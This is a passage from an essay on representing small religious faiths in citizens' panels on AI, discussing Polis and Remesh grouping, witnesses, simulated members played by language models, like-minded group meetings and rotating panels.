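In practice she will almost never be a group of her own. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains that Polis groups people by how they vote, so Jews or Sikhs can form a group only if they vote alike and differently from others. The software first uses each person's votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, whose axes reflect the disagreements that divide participants most. Someone who votes like her neighbours on 125 statements and differs on three will appear close to them. The software then divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates people most clearly.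 Gelauff found that it chose two groups in 85 of 114 conversations, most of which had a few hundred participants. When he recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, the number of groups changed in 42, so even a larger minority can't be sure of being counted as a group.

Her statements may not reach many people either. Polis shows some statements more often than others, and "pass" votes greatly lower a statement's priority. People are likely to pass on something they don't understand, such as a remark that a sensor would make the speaker break the Sabbath. By the formula Gelauff gives, a statement that five people have passed on gets about 1/1,300 of the priority of one that five people have agreed with, other things being equal. A programming error switched this ordering off between March 2025 and July 2026. When the ordering works as designed, it could hide the kind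 of unfamiliar concern a small faith would add.

Polis may be more useful to a religious coalition. If observant Jews, Muslims and conservative Christians all oppose robots that wash patients, and disagree with everyone else on related statements, they might form one of Polis's groups. The score would then protect their shared opinion, whichever faiths they belong to.

Organisers could name the groups themselves. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains that Remesh, a similar platform, usually does this. In a peacebuilding project, for example, Remesh might compare Israelis with Palestinians. It scores a statement by the lowest approval rate in any group. This works well for two large communities. With a group of one, approval can only be 0 or 100%, so a lone Buddhist who disagrees would reduce the score to zero, whatever the other 99 people thought. This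 veto would give someone a strong reason to lie about their religion.

Blair and colleagues criticise both platforms for relying on a single division into groups. They propose using every statement to divide people into those who approve it and those who don't, measuring how well a proposal does on both sides, and averaging the results. In their experiments, missing votes affected these scores much less than they affected scores from Polis. Averaging prevents one arbitrary grouping from deciding the result, but it does little for a lone believer. If she alone approves one of 128 statements, that division makes up less than 1% of the average. Another of their measures rewards a proposal when pairs of people who approve it disagree about other things, but one member of a panel of 100 belongs to only 2% of all possible pairs.

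These rules therefore give a lone member either almost no protection or a veto. Organisers could more sensibly require the panel to publish and respond to any objection, though this would only cover objections the panel had heard. The Belgian panel did something close to this when its report recorded why one man had abstained.

### Witnesses

Most panels already hear from people who are not on the panel. An organiser who wants a Jain view of care robots can invite a Jain to speak, without changing the lottery or taking a seat from anyone.

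The English jury on assisted dying heard about religion from witnesses, according to a juror's letter reproduced in Equality by Lot's *First hand testimony from the UK assisted dying citizen jury*. A professor of bioethics covered the perspectives of different faiths, and an imam gave personal testimony. The juror thought the personal testimony, which came from both sides of the debate, was the strongest evidence the jury received. She was surprised that no priest or minister spoke, but doubted that one would have said anything significantly different.

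She may be right about the conclusion a minister would have reached, but she could hardly know which experiences the minister would have described. A hospital chaplain might have had different stories from an imam. Her letter does not mention a witness from a small faith. The professor may have covered several small faiths, but someone who explains what Buddhists believe about dying can't describe what it was like to care for a Buddhist parent.

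Witnesses have some clear advantages over members. They speak to the whole panel at once, while three believers at separate tables reach only 28% of the others in one session. They can prepare, and nobody expects them to have a view on every other subject. Organisers can also invite them after learning what the panel will discuss. The members of EPFL's assembly chose their own five issues, so the organisers would have had to guess which faiths to reserve seats for, but they could have invited witnesses between the two weekends.

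A panel can also fit witnesses into its schedule. If each of six faiths sends two witnesses who speak for ten minutes each and then take questions together for another ten, the panel spends three hours on them. That is a lot for a two-day panel but manageable over three weekends.

Witnesses usually speak and leave before the panel has written any proposals, but on a new technology the important details often appear only in the drafts. A rabbi might explain the Sabbath on the first weekend without knowing that the panel will later recommend sensors in every room. An observant Jew on the panel would see the draft and object. She could also change her mind after hearing from the other members, or suggest a sensor that staff can switch off on Fridays. Witnesses also have no vote, although that matters little on an advisory panel.

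Organisers also choose witnesses themselves, whereas they draw members by lottery. They will tend to find people with titles, such as clergy, academics and heads of associations, who are used to giving an official view.

The Canberra poll offers some evidence that hearing a witness changes people's views less than talking with members of the minority in a small group. Everyone there could question an Aboriginal senator, but views still shifted more in the groups that included Aboriginal participants. However, a senator is an unusual witness because of their party ties and public record.

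Organisers can make witnesses more like members. They could invite two ordinary believers who disagree, let them move between tables to answer questions, and ask them back to comment on the drafts. A short video call before the final vote might be enough to catch the problem with the sensors. If the panel rejects their advice, it should have to explain why. The panel would then hear from a small faith twice, through people who know something about the subject, which may well be better than having one member chosen by lot who has nothing to say about it.

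### Simulated members

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also play the part of someone who is absent. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested this at a three-day student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 delegates were volunteers, not chosen by lottery, so staff and local residents were missing. At an earlier assembly, students had struggled to play absent people convincingly.

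In the one-hour test, the delegates sat in four groups and spent half an hour drafting questions for experts while the software transcribed their conversation. The software then invented three people whom the assembly's decisions might affect and gave each a short biography. The delegates chose one, such as the owner of a small local business, and read what that person disagreed with or thought the delegates had overlooked. The software could also write a question for the experts from that person's point of view.

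Delegates rated the software 6.16 on average for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, on a scale that seems to have run to 7. They rated its questions 5.42, and some found them too general. At least two groups recommended questions about the effects on small businesses. Delegates also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them than before the assembly, but they had taken part in other discussions in between, so Fulay and Roy do not attribute the change to the software.

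This result is promising for using the software to remind people of someone they have forgotten, but it is much weaker evidence that a simulation can represent that person. Delegates and facilitators judged the software, and no business owner checked what it had attributed to business owners. Students can probably tell whether a shopkeeper's worry about costs is plausible, but they would find it much harder to spot a mistake about Jain dietary rules. The software would also have to include a Jain among its invented people, and the characteristics that Fulay and Roy list for them include race, gender, income and politics, but not religion. One delegate warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices if organisers used it as a "poor substitute" for inviting them.

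Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared simulations with the people they were meant to represent. Their study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then asked four language models to answer as a member of each group, and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of real members or to outsiders' guesses.

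Models often sounded more like outsiders. On a question about life with a particular identity, the researchers compared answers on six measures for each of the four models, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. The pattern was less consistent for several other identities, and it disappeared when the models judged whether a message was offensive. Asked about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. A model playing a Buddhist might similarly mention karma when discussing computer chips.

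Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the models' training. People writing online rarely say who they are, so when a group's name appears, the writer may well be an outsider describing the group. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely answer, which reduces the variety of answers within a group, an effect the researchers call flattening. This would defeat one of the main reasons for seating several believers, since three simulated Sikhs may agree with each other far more often than three real ones.

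None of the 16 identities was religious, so applying the findings to small faiths needs an argument. If a faith has 1% of the population, nearly everyone who might mention it is an outsider, the condition Wang and colleagues think leads to misportrayal. But many small faiths have published a great deal about themselves. A model trained on sermons and scripture might describe the doctrine accurately and still sound like a member of the clergy. It would then have the same fault as an official witness, and the panel could not ask about the basis for its claims.

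The study is also dated, since Wang and colleagues ran the models in July and August 2023 and current ones are far more capable. They expected newer models trained in the same way to have the same faults, but made no claim about other training methods. Better instructions already helped somewhat. Giving a model a name common in a group, instead of the group's label, often brought its answers closer to those of real members. This could work for many Sikhs, but no name identifies a Quaker or a convert to Buddhism.

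Fulay and Roy mention research in which models predicted people's survey answers better when they had much more information about each person. To use this for a small faith, organisers would have to interview some of its members at length. If those members are willing to talk for two hours, organisers might as well invite them to speak to the panel.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, reject simulated testimony for a different reason. They think a panel should also strengthen its members' ability to deliberate, which includes facing people whose experiences make them uncomfortable. They regard the testimony of people affected by the law as one of the most consequential moments of the Irish assembly on abortion, and find it hard to imagine a language model having the same effect. Their argument rests on experience, not experiments, but it would hold even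 if simulations became perfectly accurate. It also supports human witnesses as much as reserved seats, since the people who testified were not members of the assembly.

A panel on AI has a further reason to be cautious about simulated members. The panel is supposed to judge how AI systems should behave, and it would be relying on one of those systems to learn what believers think of it. If the company that built the model has an interest in the recommendations, critics will ask whether the simulated believer approved more readily than real believers would.

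Chwalisz and colleagues accept more limited uses, such as software that points out when a group has passed over a perspective or failed to answer a strong objection. For small faiths, such software may be most useful before anyone votes. Organisers could give a model the draft recommendations and ask which religious practices each one might affect. Some answers would be wrong and others obvious, but one about motion sensors and the Sabbath would give the organisers a reason to call a synagogue.

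## Separate meetings and successive panels

If no panel of ordinary size can include a critical mass from every small faith, small faiths could hold their own meetings, take turns on successive panels, or do both. For example, a synagogue that received a draft recommendation about motion sensors could invite a dozen members to discuss it, rather than just phoning in an objection, so that nobody in the discussion would be the only Jew in the room.

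### Meetings within one group

Political scientists use the term "enclave deliberation" for discussion among people who belong to the same group or hold the same opinion. *Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) argues that public forums should include such meetings for people with little power. In mixed company, members of low-status groups often keep quiet, so the public never hears arguments that these members might have developed among themselves. They may also find it easier to change their minds among peers, because they do not have to defend the group against outsiders.

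The paper's evidence comes from one consensus conference, which organisers at Santa Clara University in California held in October 2006 on whether and how cities in Silicon Valley should build broadband networks. In this Danish format, a small panel of residents studies an issue, questions experts at a public hearing and writes recommendations that every member accepts. Such panels are usually mixed, but all 12 members of this one came from groups that seldom had broadband at home, such as people on low incomes, African-Americans, Hispanics and disabled people. Another 15 people from the same groups filled in questionnaires but did not meet.

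Over three weekends, the share of members who could explain how broadband differs from a dial-up connection rose by 25 percentage points, to more than 90%, compared with a rise of 7 points in the comparison group. Members also came to trust other people more and felt better qualified to take part in local politics, but with only 12 people these two results are only suggestive. Most other attitudes, including trust in local government, did not change. Members raised two subjects that the organisers had not: users' privacy and security, and the public's role in overseeing the networks.

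They also noticed more disagreement as they went on, and by the end all 12 could name an important example. One long argument was about free broadband for poor households. Some members feared that a free service would be worse, while a committed minority insisted that it be free. The members finally recommended a "free or discounted" service with the same speed, privacy and security that full-price customers would get.

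The study had no mixed group for comparison, so we can't tell whether these people did better apart than they would have in mixed company. They also had less in common than members of a faith do. Karpowitz and colleagues distinguish between groups that share an opinion, a position in relation to the issue, or an identity. The broadband panel mainly shared a position, while a group of Sikhs shares an identity, which makes it more likely to drift towards an extreme view. That risk may be lower with AI because it is a new issue, and the researchers think separate meetings work best on new issues, before people have tied fixed opinions to their identities.

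A separate meeting also protects believers only from outsiders, not from each other. A young woman who would speak freely in a mixed group may say little in front of her temple's elders, especially if she disagrees with them about robots.

### Whether like-minded groups grow more extreme

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "enclave deliberation" and is its best-known critic. He warns of group polarisation, in which members of a like-minded group move further in the direction they already leaned. Most of the arguments they hear support one side, and people who want the group's approval may adopt a firmer version of its view. Mistakes are also more likely to persist if nobody present disputes them. For example, believers who are uneasy about care robots might convince each other that the robots would record their prayers.

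Grönlund, Herne and Setälä tested this in Finland in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013). They surveyed residents of the Turku region about immigration and excluded those with moderate views. In spring 2012, 207 of the remaining people each attended for one day. Some groups had only critics of immigration, some had only supporters, and some had four of each. Every group had about eight members, a trained moderator, and written rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons for one's own. The researchers scored each participant's views on immigration from 0 to 14, with higher scores being more favourable.

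| Participants | Type of group | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | Mixed | Up 1.8, from 4.33 to 6.12 |
| Critics | Critics only | Up 0.67 |
| Supporters | Mixed | No significant change |
| Supporters | Supporters only | Slight rise, barely significant |

Only the groups of supporters moved as Sunstein would expect, and only slightly. Critics who talked only to each other became more favourable to immigration, though less so than critics in mixed groups. But the strongest critics were more likely to stay away on the day, so the critics' groups were milder than intended.

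The rules may explain why so little polarisation occurred. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned them to discussions with or without such rules. Like-minded groups that talked freely became more extreme, and groups with rules did not. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, report the same pattern among 187 Finnish speakers discussing the status of Swedish in Finland, apparently in the same experiment. They write that a moderator in a like-minded group should encourage members to examine their own arguments and remember that outsiders may have good reasons to disagree. The researchers tested the rules and the moderator together, so organisers who want the benefit should use both.

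These results are reassuring for separate faith meetings, but the Finnish groups are an imperfect match for them. The researchers grouped people by opinion, and in the discussions about Swedish, members of a majority talked about a minority. A dozen Jews talking about AI would probably have more varied opinions than the Finnish groups, which should reduce polarisation, but also a stronger shared identity, which should increase it.

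Opinions can become firmer without becoming worse. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that most Americans in the early 1800s would have called the abolition of slavery an extreme position. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, also object to treating polarisation as suspicious. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, they found no difference in socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profile between people whose views hardened and people whose views softened. If members of a faith object more strongly to care robots after meeting separately, the panel should judge the objection by the reasons they give.

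### From a faith meeting to a decision

Karpowitz and colleagues support separate meetings if members are exposed to a wider range of people and views before and after them. In Silicon Valley, members first read a briefing paper reviewed by an advisory panel from government, industry and community organisations, then questioned 11 experts at the hearing. The organisers sent the recommendations to governments, companies and the press, and a few months later discussed the recommendations by video with 60 representatives of cities, community groups and broadband providers. The director of the regional network project sat on the advisory panel, so the conclusions reached someone with influence. But they were only advice, and the study measured what outsiders thought of them, and good opinions are easier to win than changes in policy.

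*Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes several ways to connect separate discussions with representative samples of the public and with government. For a panel on AI, members of a faith could meet before the first weekend to choose two witnesses, and again when the drafts are ready. The witnesses would have tested their ideas on ten other believers and could tell the panel where people at the meeting had disagreed.

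Choosing participants by lot from the general population would be expensive. If 3% of people who get a letter volunteer, finding 12 volunteers from a faith that makes up 1% of the population takes about 40,000 letters. The broadband organisers distributed application forms through about 80 social service agencies and community organisations and chose from 95 applicants. They excluded anyone from an organisation that had taken a public position on the issue, and none of the people they chose held a leading role in the agencies that had recruited them. Organisers of a faith meeting could use similar rules to keep out clergy and official spokespeople, then draw lots among the remaining applicants.

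Six meetings of 12 people and a panel of 100 would involve 172 people in total. A single panel with proportional membership would need 300 to include three members from each of six faiths that each make up 1% of the population. But the panel of 100 would still have only about one member from each faith, and the rest of the panel would learn what was discussed at the meetings mainly through reports and witnesses.

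Governments and AI companies can also consult faith communities without a panel. The value of these meetings depends on who picks the participants and who has to answer them. If a company invites religious leaders it already knows and decides in private what to do with their advice, it may learn something useful, but outsiders can't tell what ordinary believers thought or whether the advice changed anything. Frazier's proposed council of 100 Americans would give faith meetings a clearer way to influence a decision. They could comment on the candidate constitutions for AI models, and the council would have to publish its replies before choosing three.

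### Taking turns on successive panels

Where panels are permanent, organisers can also spread a faith's seats over several years. The German-speaking Community of Belgium, which was due half a seat on the national AI panel, set up a standing citizens' council with rotating panels in 2019. Its members need no guaranteed minimum number of seats on these panels, but the community has a territory and a government to advise, which a small faith does not.

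Kalaycı and Micha study how to choose such a series fairly. In their example, each panel has four seats, and two groups that each make up an eighth of the population compete for the last one. One group gets that seat on the first panel, and the other gets it on the second. Across both panels, the four groups in the population hold four, two, one and one of the eight seats, exactly in proportion to their size.

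They set three requirements. Each panel must represent every group large enough to claim a seat on it. After any number of panels, all the seats filled so far must together represent the population as one large panel of that size would. Finally, everyone must have the same chance of serving at some point in the series.

A faith that makes up 0.5% of the population is too small to claim a seat on a single panel of 100, but it can claim one of the 200 seats on the first two panels. Smaller groups wait longer. Jains in England and Wales, at roughly one person in 2,400, would have to wait for 24 panels of 100 to claim one seat.

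The three requirements are hard to meet together, and none of the paper's methods fully meets all three. Kalaycı and Micha measure the distance between people, as in Micha's earlier work with Ebadian, and count a group as represented if a panel member is close enough to someone in it. In the table, "spread" measures how far apart the group's members are.

| Method | Guarantee for each panel | Guarantee over time | Loss |
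|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone for the whole series, then divide them among the panels | A proportional number of representatives, within 26 times the group's spread | The same for the complete series, within 6 times | No guarantee partway through, and all panels must be the same size |
| Build small groups inside larger ones | One representative, but the permitted distance grows roughly fourfold with each panel in the series | One representative in every running total, with weaker guarantees early in the series | Guarantees become very weak in a long series, and all panels must be the same size |
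| Link groups across running totals | None | One representative in every running total, within 19 times the spread | A single panel may leave out even a large group |

All three methods give everyone an equal chance over the series. But the second method's guarantee for each panel is very weak in a series of ten, because ten fourfold increases multiply the permitted distance by about a million. Kalaycı and Micha do not know whether any method can meet all three requirements with a fixed limit on distance.

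These loose limits don't harm a small faith if distance depends on religion alone, because all Sikhs are then at distance zero from each other, and any multiple of zero is zero. Otherwise, a non-Sikh may be close enough to stand in for them, as on a single panel. The second and third methods also guarantee only one representative, however long the series runs. After ten panels of 100, a faith with 0.5% of the population is due five members by simple proportion, but these methods could have selected only one.

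Even a perfect rotation would not give the faith a critical mass. The full list of members over ten panels would show that the faith had been included, but its five members would have served on five different panels, probably years apart, each without company or an ally from their own faith.

A small faith's seat can also come at the wrong time. Suppose the faith has a member on the first panel, which discusses bus routes, but none on the second, which discusses robots in nursing homes. The faith has had its proportional share of seats but missed the discussion that mattered to its members. If chance decides which of the two panels includes the member, this happens half the time. The faith's next member can ask the third panel to reopen the question, but by then the government may have bought the robots.

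Organisers could instead combine the seats a small faith is due over several panels and give it them all on one panel. Six faiths of 0.5% each are due three seats between them on every panel of 100. If a different faith fills all three seats each year, each faith has three members together once in six panels. The total number of seats and everyone's chance of serving over the whole series stay the same. This breaks the running-total rule, because the faith that goes last has waited through five panels when it was due a seat after two. But it gives each faith a critical mass, and organisers who know the topics in advance could match each faith's turn to a topic that affects it. However, several faiths would want their turn in the same year, such as the year the panel discusses nursing-home robots.

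The methods also require organisers to know the number and sizes of the panels at the start and to select people for panels that may be years away. A woman chosen today as a Buddhist for a panel in 2032 may have moved, died or changed her religion by then. In practice, organisers draw from the few people who volunteer, whereas the theory assumes that anyone selected will serve.

### Combining panels and settling conflicts

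Several panels can also work on the same question at the same time. Spada and Peixoto suggest averaging the results of many independent panels, but they acknowledge that this would be costly and that they knew of nobody who had tried it.

For a small faith, parallel panels could be worse than one large panel. If organisers split 300 people at random into ten panels of 30, three believers end up on three different panels 73% of the time, and averaging the panels' results then dilutes any influence they had. Suppose one believer persuades her panel to reject motion sensors, and support there falls to 20% while it stays at 80% on the other nine. The average is still 74%. An organiser who looked only at the average would miss the most useful result, that the one panel to hear the objection changed its mind. The ten panels should therefore exchange their reasons before anyone combines their votes.

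Spada and Peixoto prefer two other ways to justify panels, neither of which requires a panel to mirror the population. One is to correct a known failure of inclusion. In 2014, for example, the Canadian organisation Mass LBP ran an assembly with seats reserved for renters after a planning process in Vancouver had failed to recruit them. Spada and Peixoto say this is practical only once somebody has identified the failure. Nobody can identify such a failure for small faiths on AI panels while organisers do not publish members' religions, so the first step would be an anonymous count.

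Their other justification is that a lottery keeps organised minorities from taking over. When the Obama White House let the public submit questions online and vote on them, seven of the ten most popular budget questions were about legalising marijuana, after a lobby group's campaign. A large church with a mailing list could dominate an open consultation on AI in the same way, and small faiths would be among the losers. A lottery protects small faiths from this even when it gives them no seats.

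Once several bodies have reported, someone has to deal with their disagreements. Rankings of the same list of options are easy to combine, but Spada and Peixoto warn that when panels write their own proposals, nobody can simply add up the resulting lists. They do not name a body to reconcile the lists. The ministry that commissioned the work could do so, but Spada and Peixoto cite research that governments tend to pick the proposals they like, and conflicting reports would make that easier. A joint committee with one delegate from each faith would again make each delegate the only member of their faith in the room.

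The main panel is probably the best choice, because it is the only one of these bodies whose members come from the whole population. If it rejects a faith meeting's advice, it should have to explain why in writing, and the ministry should publish both the advice and the explanation. This arrangement would also help when two faith meetings disagree. A Jewish meeting might ask for sensors that staff can switch off on the Sabbath, while a Hindu meeting worried about falls might ask for sensors that nobody can switch off. The panel could recommend that residents or their families choose between the two when the resident moves in.
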